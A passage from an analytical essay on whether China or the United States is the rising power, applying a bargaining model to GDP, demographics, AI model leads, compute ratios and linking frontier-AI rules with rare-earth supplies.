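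The forecasts for 2026 show how this works. SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026) lists real growth of 4.5 percent for China and 2.3 percent for the United States, and inflation of 1 percent and 3.6 percent. Growth and inflation together would raise Chinese GDP by about 5.5 percent in yuan and American GDP by about 6 percent in dollars. At a fixed exchange rate, China would therefore slip slightly relative to the United States in a year when its real growth was almost twice as fast. Its ratio rises to 66 percent in the forecast mainly because the yuan is stronger. (Consumer prices stand in here for the prices of everything an economy produces, so the result is approximate.)

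Purchasing-power parity (PPP) removes most of this effect by valuing both countries' output at common prices. On that measure, China's economy was about a third larger than America's in 2025, according to DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* (2026). Business Today's *China's global economic rise is 'remarkable'; India overtakes US in world savings* describes a paper by Indian government advisers that puts China at almost 20 percent of world output and the United States at 14.6 percent. China's share is now about what America's was in 1992. According to the same paper, China accounts for 30 percent of world investment and the United States for 12 percent, which suggests the gap in physical capacity will keep widening for some time.

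Neither measure suits every purpose. Doshi prefers PPP because a state pays its soldiers and builds its weapons and roads at local prices. But a government that buys foreign oil or advanced chips, or lends money to other governments, pays at market exchange rates. China still depends on imports for some of what frontier AI requires, so the market-rate figures reflect more than a strong dollar. PPP and manufacturing output are better guides for a long war fought mostly with domestically made equipment.

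### Whether China has already peaked

The rival view is that China has already peaked. The Business Times' *AI is not enough to arrest China’s decline*, an opinion column, dates the peak to 2021. China's share of world GDP at market exchange rates has since fallen from 18 to 16.5 percent, while the American share has risen to 26 percent. StatisticsTimes (2026), using IMF data, also puts the peak in 2021, at 18.5 percent.

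Much of this rests on the market-rate figures, which have the problems just described. The word "peak" is also ambiguous. China's growth rate certainly peaked long ago, but China still gains on the United States as long as it grows faster. The IMF expects Chinese growth to fall to 4 percent in 2027, compared with 2.3 percent for the United States.

The column's more serious claim is that independent estimates of China's real growth are closer to zero than to the official target of 4.5 to 5 percent. If those estimates are right, the PPP figures are wrong too. If China's economy is now 34 percent larger than America's at PPP and the American economy grows at 2.3 percent a year, Chinese growth of 4 percent would widen the lead to about 45 percent in five years. Chinese growth of only 1 percent would shrink it to about 25 percent, leaving China with the larger economy but in relative decline.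 Physical counts are harder to dispute, and the robot figures come from an international trade body rather than Beijing's statisticians, but a country can install many robots while the rest of its economy stagnates.

China may be shifting resources from property to industry. Minfin reports that in the first nine months of 2026 Chinese high-tech output rose 14.3 percent while investment in property development fell by more than 20 percent. Doshi accepts that the housing slump is serious and that China is wasting a great deal of capital, but he argues that the state has made the country more competitive by redirecting lending from property to industry. This works only while someone buys the goods. Chinese households are spending cautiously, so the factories depend on foreign customers, whose governments can raise tariffs. Doshi wants the United States and its allies to impose joint tariffs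 against Chinese overcapacity.

China's total debt, including households and companies, is about 300 percent of GDP. Doshi replies that the American figure is similar, and that China could cope if it repaired its local governments' finances. The comparison supports his case less than it seems to because, as he concedes, it also matters who owes the money and to whom, and local governments carry much of the strain in China.

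The strongest argument that China's power is peaking is demographic, because today's birth rates largely fix the size of the workforce in 20 years. On current trends China's population will halve by 2100. Doshi replies that ageing will take time to weaken China. He told Schneider that it would do little strategic harm for another 20 years or so, though in *Balancing a Bigger China* he put the figure at ten to fifteen years. He says that China's ratio of workers to dependants will not fall to Japan's current level until about 2050, and that robots can replace some of the missing workers.

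How much that delay matters depends on the discount factor in the bargaining model. If δ is 0.9 and a period is a year, everything more than ten years away has 35 percent of the total weight, and everything more than 20 years away has 12 percent. With δ at 0.95, the figures are 60 and 36 percent. A patient Chinese government should therefore worry a lot about population decline even if Doshi's dates are right, while an impatient one could reasonably ignore it. Fertility forecasts are also uncertain, as *The Global Transition* showed with the gap between its two sets of projections.

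Doshi considers political succession the most likely cause of Chinese failure. Deng Xiaoping chose the two leaders who followed him, but Xi Jinping has no obvious successor and has alienated powerful families. The Communist Party has survived worse crises, including the Cultural Revolution, and has studied the Soviet collapse closely. Nobody can usefully estimate the probability of a botched succession, and a strategy that depended on one would be a gamble.

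Other scholars accept that China is near its peak but draw a more worrying conclusion. In *Danger Zone* (2022), Michael Beckley and Hal Brands argue that a rising power whose growth stalls tends to become more aggressive, because its leaders see their chances slipping away. In the bargaining model, such a state has changed from rising to declining and now has a reason to act early. A declining China might therefore be more dangerous in the years before the 2040s, even if it is easier to outcompete by then.

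### What Chinese leaders say about time

In January 2021 Xi told senior officials that time and momentum were on China's side. He spoke during the pandemic and days after the attack on the US Capitol, when American disorder was easy to point to. Party officials used a similar slogan in those years, that the East was rising and the West declining.

Doshi (2021) argues in *The long game* that China has tried for decades to displace American power through a sequence of strategies, the earliest of which aimed only to blunt it. Under Deng, the official guidance was to hide China's capabilities and bide its time, which is close to a rising state's best strategy in the bargaining model. In Doshi's account, Beijing became more ambitious after the financial crisis of 2008, and again after Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's first election.

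More recent documents are less triumphant. The party's 2022 congress described a period of both strategic opportunities and risks, with more events that are hard to foresee, and the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan repeated that description. The plan reflects a belief that industry will turn AI into growth. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a shift in AI research towards physical applications, with robots as a main driver of growth. The government's "AI+" initiative, launched in August 2025, aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach usage rates above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. These targets concern diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, and do not depend on China having the best models.

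Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. A government that expects to decline has good reason to claim that time favours it, because a rival who believes the claim may settle sooner and concede more. Spending plans are stronger evidence because they cost money, but a government would also invest in robots if it feared a shortage of workers. The 2021 remark is slightly stronger evidence than a speech to foreigners would be, because Xi was addressing his own officials, though he presumably expected them to repeat it.

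### Settle early or wait

If China is the rising state, the advice for Washington is to seek a permanent settlement while its lead in AI is still large. Every year of delay would mean bargaining with a stronger China, and once the United States lost its AI lead, it would have less to offer in exchange for lasting terms. But as in the earlier example with a peak, a Chinese government that foresaw the American decline would not sign while American power was at its height.

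Beijing's best course would be to decline permanent terms, accept short agreements that lower the risk of war, and get safely through the years of American advantage. Waiting would no longer be the safe choice if Chinese leaders came to expect a sudden and lasting American breakthrough. And because China's workforce will eventually shrink, waiting makes sense only for a limited time, perhaps until some point in the 2040s on Doshi's dates.

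Doshi accepts that the United States can't match China alone, but he proposes "allied scale" rather than an early settlement. He and Campbell use the term to mean pooling industry, technology and military strength with partners. He counts the European Union, Britain, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Australia and New Zealand as partners. Together with them, the United States has more than twice China's GDP at PPP and about half of world manufacturing, while China has a third. Japanese and South Korean firms would help rebuild American shipyards, for instance, and the United States would share more of its best military technology in return. If this worked, the relevant balance would be between China and the whole group, and Washington would have much less reason to settle early.

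The totals assume that every partner would act with Washington in a crisis, which India in particular has never promised to do. The Trump administration has also raised tariffs on allies and threatened to take territory from one of them. Doshi argues that the alliances have recovered from worse quarrels, including those over Vietnam and Iraq, but he admits that rebuilding trust will take time. If the partners do not act together, his own figures support settling soon.

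It would also be hard to hold China to an early settlement. China's growing strength lies in factories, power stations and supply chains, which it would be very unlikely to dismantle for a treaty. Doshi makes the same point in another context: "Poured concrete is poured concrete". By 2040 China could ask for new terms, and the United States, having already traded away its AI advantage, would have little leverage to refuse except its allies.

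## The case that the United States is the rising state

The case for the United States rests on its lead in AI, where American companies make the best models and have far more chips to run them on. Both advantages may compound once AI systems do much of the AI research. Doshi's comparison with Britain holds only if a larger rival can learn the leader's methods. If AI speeds up AI research enough, the leader could invent new methods faster than the rival learns the old ones, which would make the United States the rising state as well as the leading one.

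### How a lead could compound

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential early version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to automate AI research and make about a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. A country's lead of a few months over its rival would then matter far more than it does today.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a fuller recent version of this case. It starts from compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models. A lab with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments. Researchers find better algorithms through experiments, so a lead in chips becomes a lead in algorithms. As models take over more of the research, each generation helps build the next, and the lab with more chips can run more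 of these AI researchers.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks China's large supply of engineers will not make up for its shortage of chips. It argues that algorithmic secrets leak, so neither country can get far ahead in methods, and that if there is a gap, the United States is probably ahead. Finding new algorithms also takes compute, which makes talent less valuable than it seems. But leaks also weaken the compounding argument, because if the leader's discoveries soon reach its rival, only the part of the lead that comes from chips can last.

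Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones now and could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. The larger lead depends on Washington closing the routes by which Chinese labs still get American chips and stopping those labs from training their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic expects that Chinese labs would remain only a few months behind without these measures.

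Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would profit from limits on them, so its estimates need outside support. Its forecasts have also slipped. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critical newsletter post, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027. The company now expects transformative AI by 2028. One delay does not refute the argument, but it matters to a government being advised to wait.

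### How far ahead American models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of this index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that, through the end of 2025, the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Nearly all leading Chinese models in that period were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them, so the best open-weight model often serves as a stand-in for the best Chinese one.

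Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap between open and closed models by comparing the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used Epoch's index to estimate the overall lead of American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, with earlier closed models.

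| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Mozilla, length of tasks, open and closed models | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Institute for Progress, Chinese and American models | by October 2026 | 6.5 months |
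| Barry, cyber skills, open and closed models | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates of the gap come partly from a lenient test. For its four-month estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model was significantly better. If the open model must also have the higher score, the gap is six months. The difference in scores gives a similar figure. In April 2026, for example, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of eight points equals about seven months of progress.

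Epoch thinks its estimate may still be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones, and American labs do not always release their best models. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the lead than four. Brookings, another Washington think tank, gives a looser estimate of the Chinese lag, at several months or more.

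Reports that China has almost caught up usually express the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a gap of 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 (The Next Web, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June (The Next Web, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3 percent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

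Such percentages can mislead. The Stanford figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Dividing that difference by 1,464 gives a percentage with very little meaning. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also warn against measuring every generation of models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. For instance, once the best models come close to a perfect score on a test, the gap on that test has to shrink.

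The ranking changed quickly in 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis in July, a day after its release. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Some of this gap comes from a new mix of tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article also reports that the lag could grow to nine months, because Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American labs have made distillation harder. So if the American lead is growing, much of the reason is that China has less access to American technology. A lead that grew while access stayed the same would be stronger evidence for compounding.

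### Chips and spending

The American advantage is much larger in compute than in models. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. The capital spending figures in the table are Goldman Sachs projections for five American and four Chinese companies, cited in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

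| Measure | United States | China | US share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power available | about 16 | 1 | 0.94 |
| AI computing power made | about 50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Capital spending by large technology companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | 0.88 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 0.96 |

The last row exaggerates the difference because private investment excludes Chinese government funds. The gap between individual labs is also wide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

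These numbers show that the United States leads, but it is less clear from them whether the lead is growing. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, which would double the ratio between them. In spending, however, Heffernan gives growth of about 76 percent for the American companies in 2026 and more than 80 percent for the Chinese ones, so the ratio stays close to 7.5 to one. Anthropic also quotes a study in which the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls. That is less than the 16 times it supposedly has already, so the two estimates must count compute differently.

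The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold US advantage in compute would put China about 13 months behind if compute were all that mattered. 80,000 Hours reports that distillation closes roughly half of this gap, which helps Chinese labs as much as having four times as many chips would. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

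The figures fit a simple rule in which each doubling of the compute ratio adds about three and a quarter months to the lead. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, or 13 months, and distillation cancels two of them. If the United States ended distillation completely, its lead would grow from about 6.5 months to 13, near the bottom of Anthropic's range for 2028. Even then, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's compute. This rule rests on a single set of estimates and assumes that AI progress continues at its present speed, but it shows how hard a long lead is to build. It also implies that a constant ratio gives a constant lead, so after the one-time gain from ending distillation, the lead would grow only if the compute ratio did.

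Washington has some control over the ratio. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy these chips legally, smuggle them or rent them in other countries. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

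### A lead can stay the same size

A state can be far ahead without rising. If its lead stays constant, it can expect the same share from a settlement later as it would get now, so the lead gives it no reason to delay.

Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, and Chinese models are four months behind. China's models then handle tasks half as long as America's. A year later both countries' models handle tasks eight times as long as before, and China's are still half as long as America's. If task length is a rough measure of AI power, the US share of the two countries' total is 0.67 on both dates.

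| Chinese lag | Time for task length to double | American task length compared with China's | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times | 0.67 |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 times | 0.89 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times | 0.94 |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1.4 times | 0.59 |

The share depends on the lag divided by the doubling time. The United States can therefore rise if China falls more months behind, or if progress speeds up so that the same lag produces a larger gap. This makes the compounding argument more precise. Suppose AI research becomes so automated that the doubling time falls from four months to one once models reach a certain level. American models get there first and double four times in the next four months, while Chinese models double only once, so the American advantage grows from two times to 16. Chinese models then reach the same level and speed up too,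 and the advantage stays at 16 times, although China has been four months behind throughout.

If American models returned to doubling every four months, Chinese models would still have four more months of rapid progress, and the American advantage would shrink back to two times. The US share would peak and fall as in the earlier example, but much faster. To keep its gains, the United States would need China to progress more slowly as well as later. A large compute advantage could bring this about if automated research needs a lot of chips. If American models doubled every month and Chinese models every two months, the American advantage would double every two months for as long as those rates held.

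The evidence so far does not show that a month of lead is becoming more valuable. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, so each month of lead has been worth a little over one point throughout. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla calculates the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla supports open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy. A trend based on a few models can also change with the next release, as the November scores suggest.

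The United States could also rise while its AI lead stayed the same size, because AI's weight w in the formula for the net trajectory may grow as AI becomes more useful. Suppose the US share is 0.67 for AI and 0.32 for economic power, measured as its share of the two countries' manufacturing. If w rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the net US share goes from 0.41 to 0.49, even though neither of those shares changes. This is probably the more realistic version of the American case, because the United States already has about 94 percent of the two countries' AI computing power. It has little room to increase that share, but compute could still become more important.

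Some of the value of a lead is hard to see on an index. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. In one month, developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. A lead of a few months can let a country find its own flaws before its rival can exploit them, which a tie would not. That benefit may vanish once the rival has an equally good model, which 80,000 Hours expects within months.

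The case for a rising United States would be stronger if China's lag grew on several independent measures for a year or more, and kept growing after the one-time effect of tighter controls. Another sign would be faster progress at American labs that Chinese labs failed to match a few months later. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, suggests watching total compute as well as the best model. He expected Chinese models to match American ones while the United States kept many more chips, which it could use to run AI on a much larger scale. On that view, a closing gap on benchmarks would not prove American decline, but a falling ratio of American to Chinese compute would be a serious warning.

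### Postponing a settlement

If the United States is the rising state, it should postpone binding offers until it is stronger. The terms of a permanent settlement now would reflect a lead of about half a year, while those of one reached in 2028 might reflect a lead of one or two years. In the meantime, the United States would protect its advantage in chips, make distillation harder, and agree only to short or limited deals. Anthropic takes a similar position. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety now, but thinks engagement works best when the American lead is large, and that such a lead is necessary to get favourable terms from authoritarian states.

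American officials have also linked the lead to negotiations. On 14 May 2026, during President Trump's meeting with Xi in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. He said the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" because "we are in the lead". He doubted that the same talks would be possible if China were as far ahead, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that in the same interview Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails.

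Bessent's remark supports negotiating from a lead, but not waiting for a bigger one. A state that thinks its bargaining position is good today may want to use it before it gets worse. He expected a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI, which could be a reason to wait, but that jump would not widen the lead if Chinese models matched it six months later. The protocol is also a limited agreement that leaves each country free to build stronger AI. Either a rising or a declining state could sign it without giving up much, so the agreement does not show which one Washington believes the United States is.

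Whether the United States gains by waiting depends mostly on how long its AI gains last. In the earlier example, the US share of AI power jumps from 0.67 to 0.94. If the US economic share stays at 0.32 and the two shares have equal weight, the net US share rises from 0.49 to 0.63. If the jump comes next year and is permanent, the path is worth as much to the United States as a constant share of 0.62, so it should refuse a permanent settlement at 0.49. If the jump lasts only a year before China regains its old position, the path is worth just 0.51. The United States would then gain so little by waiting that a small benefit from an early agreement could outweigh it.

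Waiting also becomes riskier as the case for it gets stronger. If AI has three quarters of the weight instead of half, the same jump raises the net US share from 0.58 to 0.79. With the earlier values for patience and the cost of war, fighting before the jump is worth 3.70 to China, while the best offer the United States could credibly make is worth 3.38. China would do better to attack first, unless war cost both sides more than assumed here.

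Advice to wait also needs a date or a condition for stopping, and the American debate has not produced one. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argues that democracies can slow down AI development only by as much as they lead, so they should keep the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes him and reports that when she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China would make any lead seem too small, because people would keep finding new Chinese advantages to worry about, such as electricity or talent. She was writing about when to slow AI development, but the same difficulty applies to deciding when to settle. A government that always expects a better offer in two years will never settle, and if its lead peaks in the meantime, it will learn this only after its bargaining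 position has begun to weaken.

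## The case that each is rising in its own domain

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the AI competition is splitting into several domains, with no single race to win, and that an edge in one domain does not automatically bring an edge in the others. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in part of the field. That would not make both countries rising states overall, since their shares of total power still add up to one. But if most bargaining is about narrower issues, each government's position could improve with time on some of them.

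### Kahl's four domains

Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discussed a similar split two months earlier in an interview, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*. The table combines the two accounts.

| Domain | Who leads | Kahl's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | United States, by months | American models are the best, but the difference is already marginal for translation or routine code |
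| Computing infrastructure | United States, by years | American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 percent |
| Adoption in other countries | Contested | American firms go where the customers are, while China subsidises cheaper systems in poorer countries |
| Physical systems | China | China installs about nine times as many industrial robots |

According to Kahl's figures, the United States has five to seven times as much compute as China, while 80,000 Hours reports 16 times as much. The size of the lead depends on what is counted, but the United States is well ahead by every estimate.

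He thought the split became more likely in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. Good-enough chips would help Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and put AI into machines and factories, while American firms kept their lead in advanced AI services. Washington has since tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, which makes the split less likely.

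In the interview, Kahl described the result as a faster version of today's economy. The United States already dominates global services such as finance, while China dominates industrial production, and AI could strengthen both trends.

Most of his evidence shows who leads, however, and a state can lead without rising. He says the American lead in models has shrunk from one or two years to about six months. If so, the United States is ahead but losing ground at the frontier, and under the bargaining model Washington should settle the rules for frontier models soon. The case that the United States is rising in AI would have to rest on its compute or on the wider gap in test scores in late 2026.

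Analysts also choose how many domains to count. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted five races, including the use of AI by national security agencies and a "race to the bottom" on safety that they want both countries to avoid. They gave the United States a narrow lead in innovation and considered its position in the other four far more precarious. These divisions matter because governments can bargain separately only over issues they can keep separate.

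### Two different bets

*America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin Global, describes a similar division. It credits the United States with better core technology and China with faster construction and wider use. It calls these advantages non-overlapping, which is too strong, since Chinese models are only months behind and both countries are competing for the same foreign customers. Its other claim, that the two countries depend on and constrain each other, has more support.

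In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compare the two countries' AI strategies as investments. American investors are betting that frontier AI will raise productivity very soon. China makes narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer services, and expects useful applications to pay off before the best models do.

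Gray and Gary doubt that China has a clear lead in adoption, because the surveys contradict each other. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. McKinsey found almost no difference in 2025. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 26 percent of working-age Americans and 15 percent of working-age Chinese used AI. On those figures, China would still have about 2.6 users for every American user.

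Each bet could fail for a different reason. According to CSIS, the American economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software, so a loss of confidence in AI would hurt the economy badly. In China, firms compete so hard for state support that they earn little. Total profits in the electric vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

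The two economies also rely on each other. Airbnb uses an AI model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service, and 286 Chinese companies are listed on American exchanges. Gray and Gary doubt that either country can reach its goals without the other's strengths. Each government therefore has something the other wants when they bargain.

### Why separate disputes stay unsettled

If each dispute depended on its own kind of power, the government gaining that power would prefer to wait, while the other would want permanent terms. Washington would avoid lasting limits on frontier models but seek a lasting guarantee of rare-earth supplies. Beijing would seek those limits but keep its freedom to restrict rare earths.

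The diplomacy of 2026 is consistent with each state rising in its own domain. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* reports that Trump and Xi had trade, Taiwan, rare earths and AI on the same agenda in September. Their May meeting had led to an agreement to begin government talks on AI, but not to an AI treaty or a deal on sharing chips. Ordinary mistrust could also explain why they reached no treaty or chip deal.

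### Linking frontier rules to rare earths

A package can settle two disputes that would stay deadlocked if negotiated separately. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models two policies, with changes to each blocked by a different party's veto. When a negotiator combines them, each party's gain on one policy can make up for its loss on the other.

The same thing can happen when power is shifting. Suppose the United States and China have two disputes, one over rules for frontier AI models and one over the supply of rare earths. The US share in each dispute measures how well the terms suit the United States. Again using invented numbers, both shares are 0.50 now. In the next period, the US share rises to 0.70 on frontier rules and falls to 0.30 on rare earths, and both stay there.

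With δ at 0.9, waiting is worth as much to the United States as a permanent share of 0.68 on frontier rules (0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.70) and 0.32 on rare earths. On either issue, a smaller permanent share would leave the United States worse off than waiting, and a larger one would leave China worse off. So unless settling itself saves money, neither dispute alone has permanent terms that both governments prefer to waiting.

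Now suppose the United States cares 1.5 times as much about rare earths as about frontier rules, and China cares 1.5 times as much about frontier rules as about rare earths. Each government values the dispute it cares less about at 1. The table shows what each gains or loses per period if they fix the terms at an even split instead of waiting.

| Permanent even split on | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
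| Frontier rules only | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| Rare earths only | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| Both together | +0.09 | +0.09 |

Washington would refuse the first deal and Beijing the second, but both would sign the package.

The general condition is simple. Let u be the value to the United States of one point on frontier rules, measured in points on rare earths, and let k be the same value for China. If the United States concedes x points on frontier rules and receives y points on rare earths, both governments gain when:

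u < y/x < k

In the example, u is 0.67, k is 1.5 and y/x is 1. If u equals k, the governments rank the disputes alike and no exchange can help both. If u is larger than k, they can still trade, but in the opposite direction: the United States would take more than 0.68 on frontier rules and leave China more on rare earths.

Linking the two disputes also makes the agreement easier to enforce. After the shift, the package is worth 1.25 per period to the United States, while renegotiating both disputes would be worth 1.15 (0.70 + 1.5 × 0.30). If breaking one part of the package ended the other, the United States would do better to keep the agreement, and by symmetry so would China. An even split on frontier rules alone would be harder to enforce, because the United States could raise its share from 0.50 to 0.70 by breaking it.

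This protection lasts only while each government remains weak in the other's domain. If other countries opened new refineries and the US share on rare earths settled at 0.40 instead of 0.30, renegotiating would be worth 1.30 to the United States, which would then abandon the package. China would have the same incentive to abandon it if its AI models caught up.

It is also unclear whether the two governments value the disputes so differently. *Войната за AI могъщество*, a Bulgarian summary of another Foreign Affairs analysis, describes China as strong in energy and rare earths but short of advanced chips, and the United States as the reverse. That suggests each would concede a lot to get what it lacks. But Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*. If Washington also cared 1.5 times as much about frontier rules as about rare earths, it would lose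 0.09 per period under the even package and would refuse it.

### What else a package needs

Neither government knows for certain how the other ranks the disputes. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, shows that talks on two issues can reveal the ranking even when a state loses nothing by making a threat. If there is only one issue, the threatened state learns nothing from such a threat, because a state that would never fight has every reason to claim that it would. With two issues, a state can admit that one is unimportant, which makes its threat over the other more believable. In his example, the threatened state at first sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will fight over the first issue, and it becomes certain once the rival says that only this issue matters.

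Trager illustrates the idea with President Kennedy, who wanted to show firmness over Berlin in 1961 and told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that they were not talking about Laos. Trager also reports James Morrow's objection that proposing a link may make a state look weak.

Linkage can also be a form of pressure. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) distinguishes exchanges that benefit both sides from attempts to extend dominance from one issue to another. President Nixon did the latter when he tied the return of Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports, which Tokyo reluctantly accepted. China's rare-earth restrictions in 2025 also look more like pressure than an offer to trade.

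*Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* started from the premise that scholars had little systematic evidence on whether linking issues makes agreements more likely or more durable, only some suggestive case studies and a few indirect tests.

Frontier rules are also harder to trade than tariffs because they affect future power. Powell treats bargaining over such issues as a distinct commitment problem. If limits on American models also weakened the United States in later disputes, including one over Taiwan, it would lose more than the 0.18 in the example.

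*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) is more hopeful. In its model, states can bargain over the resources that decide wars as well as over territory. They never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise be, because the rising state can give up some of those resources in advance. Chadefaux adds that third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility (how well one thing can stand in for another) can make such deals not worth making. Verification is another obstacle. Kahl points out that inspectors can count bombers on a runway, but would find it much harder to check limits on a technology that is part of everything.

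### A crisis over Taiwan

A crisis over Taiwan would draw on every kind of power at once, so judging which state is rising in such a crisis requires adding the domains up. American AI depends on advanced chips made in Taiwan. Kahl himself says that plans to stop a Chinese invasion increasingly rely on thousands or tens of thousands of cheap, partly autonomous drones, which require both AI and factories. China could restrict rare earths, and the United States could cut off chips. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* notes that Chinese leaders already see AI as a driver of "comprehensive national power".

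The reply is that total power limits a peacetime bargain but does not decide all its terms. The model of Herrera and colleagues implies that peacetime leverage matters more when a war would do more damage, and a war between two nuclear powers would do a great deal. Domain-by-domain bargaining could therefore describe ordinary years quite well, but would be a poor guide once either government seriously considered fighting.

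Kahl also thinks the kind of power matters, not only the total. In Ukraine, drones and AI tools have made it very hard for either side to take territory, and he wants the Pentagon to use similar tools to make a landing on Taiwan impossible. To do that, the defenders would need enough of the right equipment rather than more power overall. They would still have to manufacture it in large quantities, and China has the advantage in large-scale manufacturing.

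### A technology that spreads

The effects of AI may not stay in its own domain either. Kahl calls it a general-purpose technology that will be "laced into all the things", as electricity is. He expects the countries that use it best to have stronger economies and to develop better drugs, missiles and ships. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, says that AI is becoming "the whole ballgame" in geopolitics. If so, an American lead in models could eventually become a lead in industry, in which case China's economic gains would not last.

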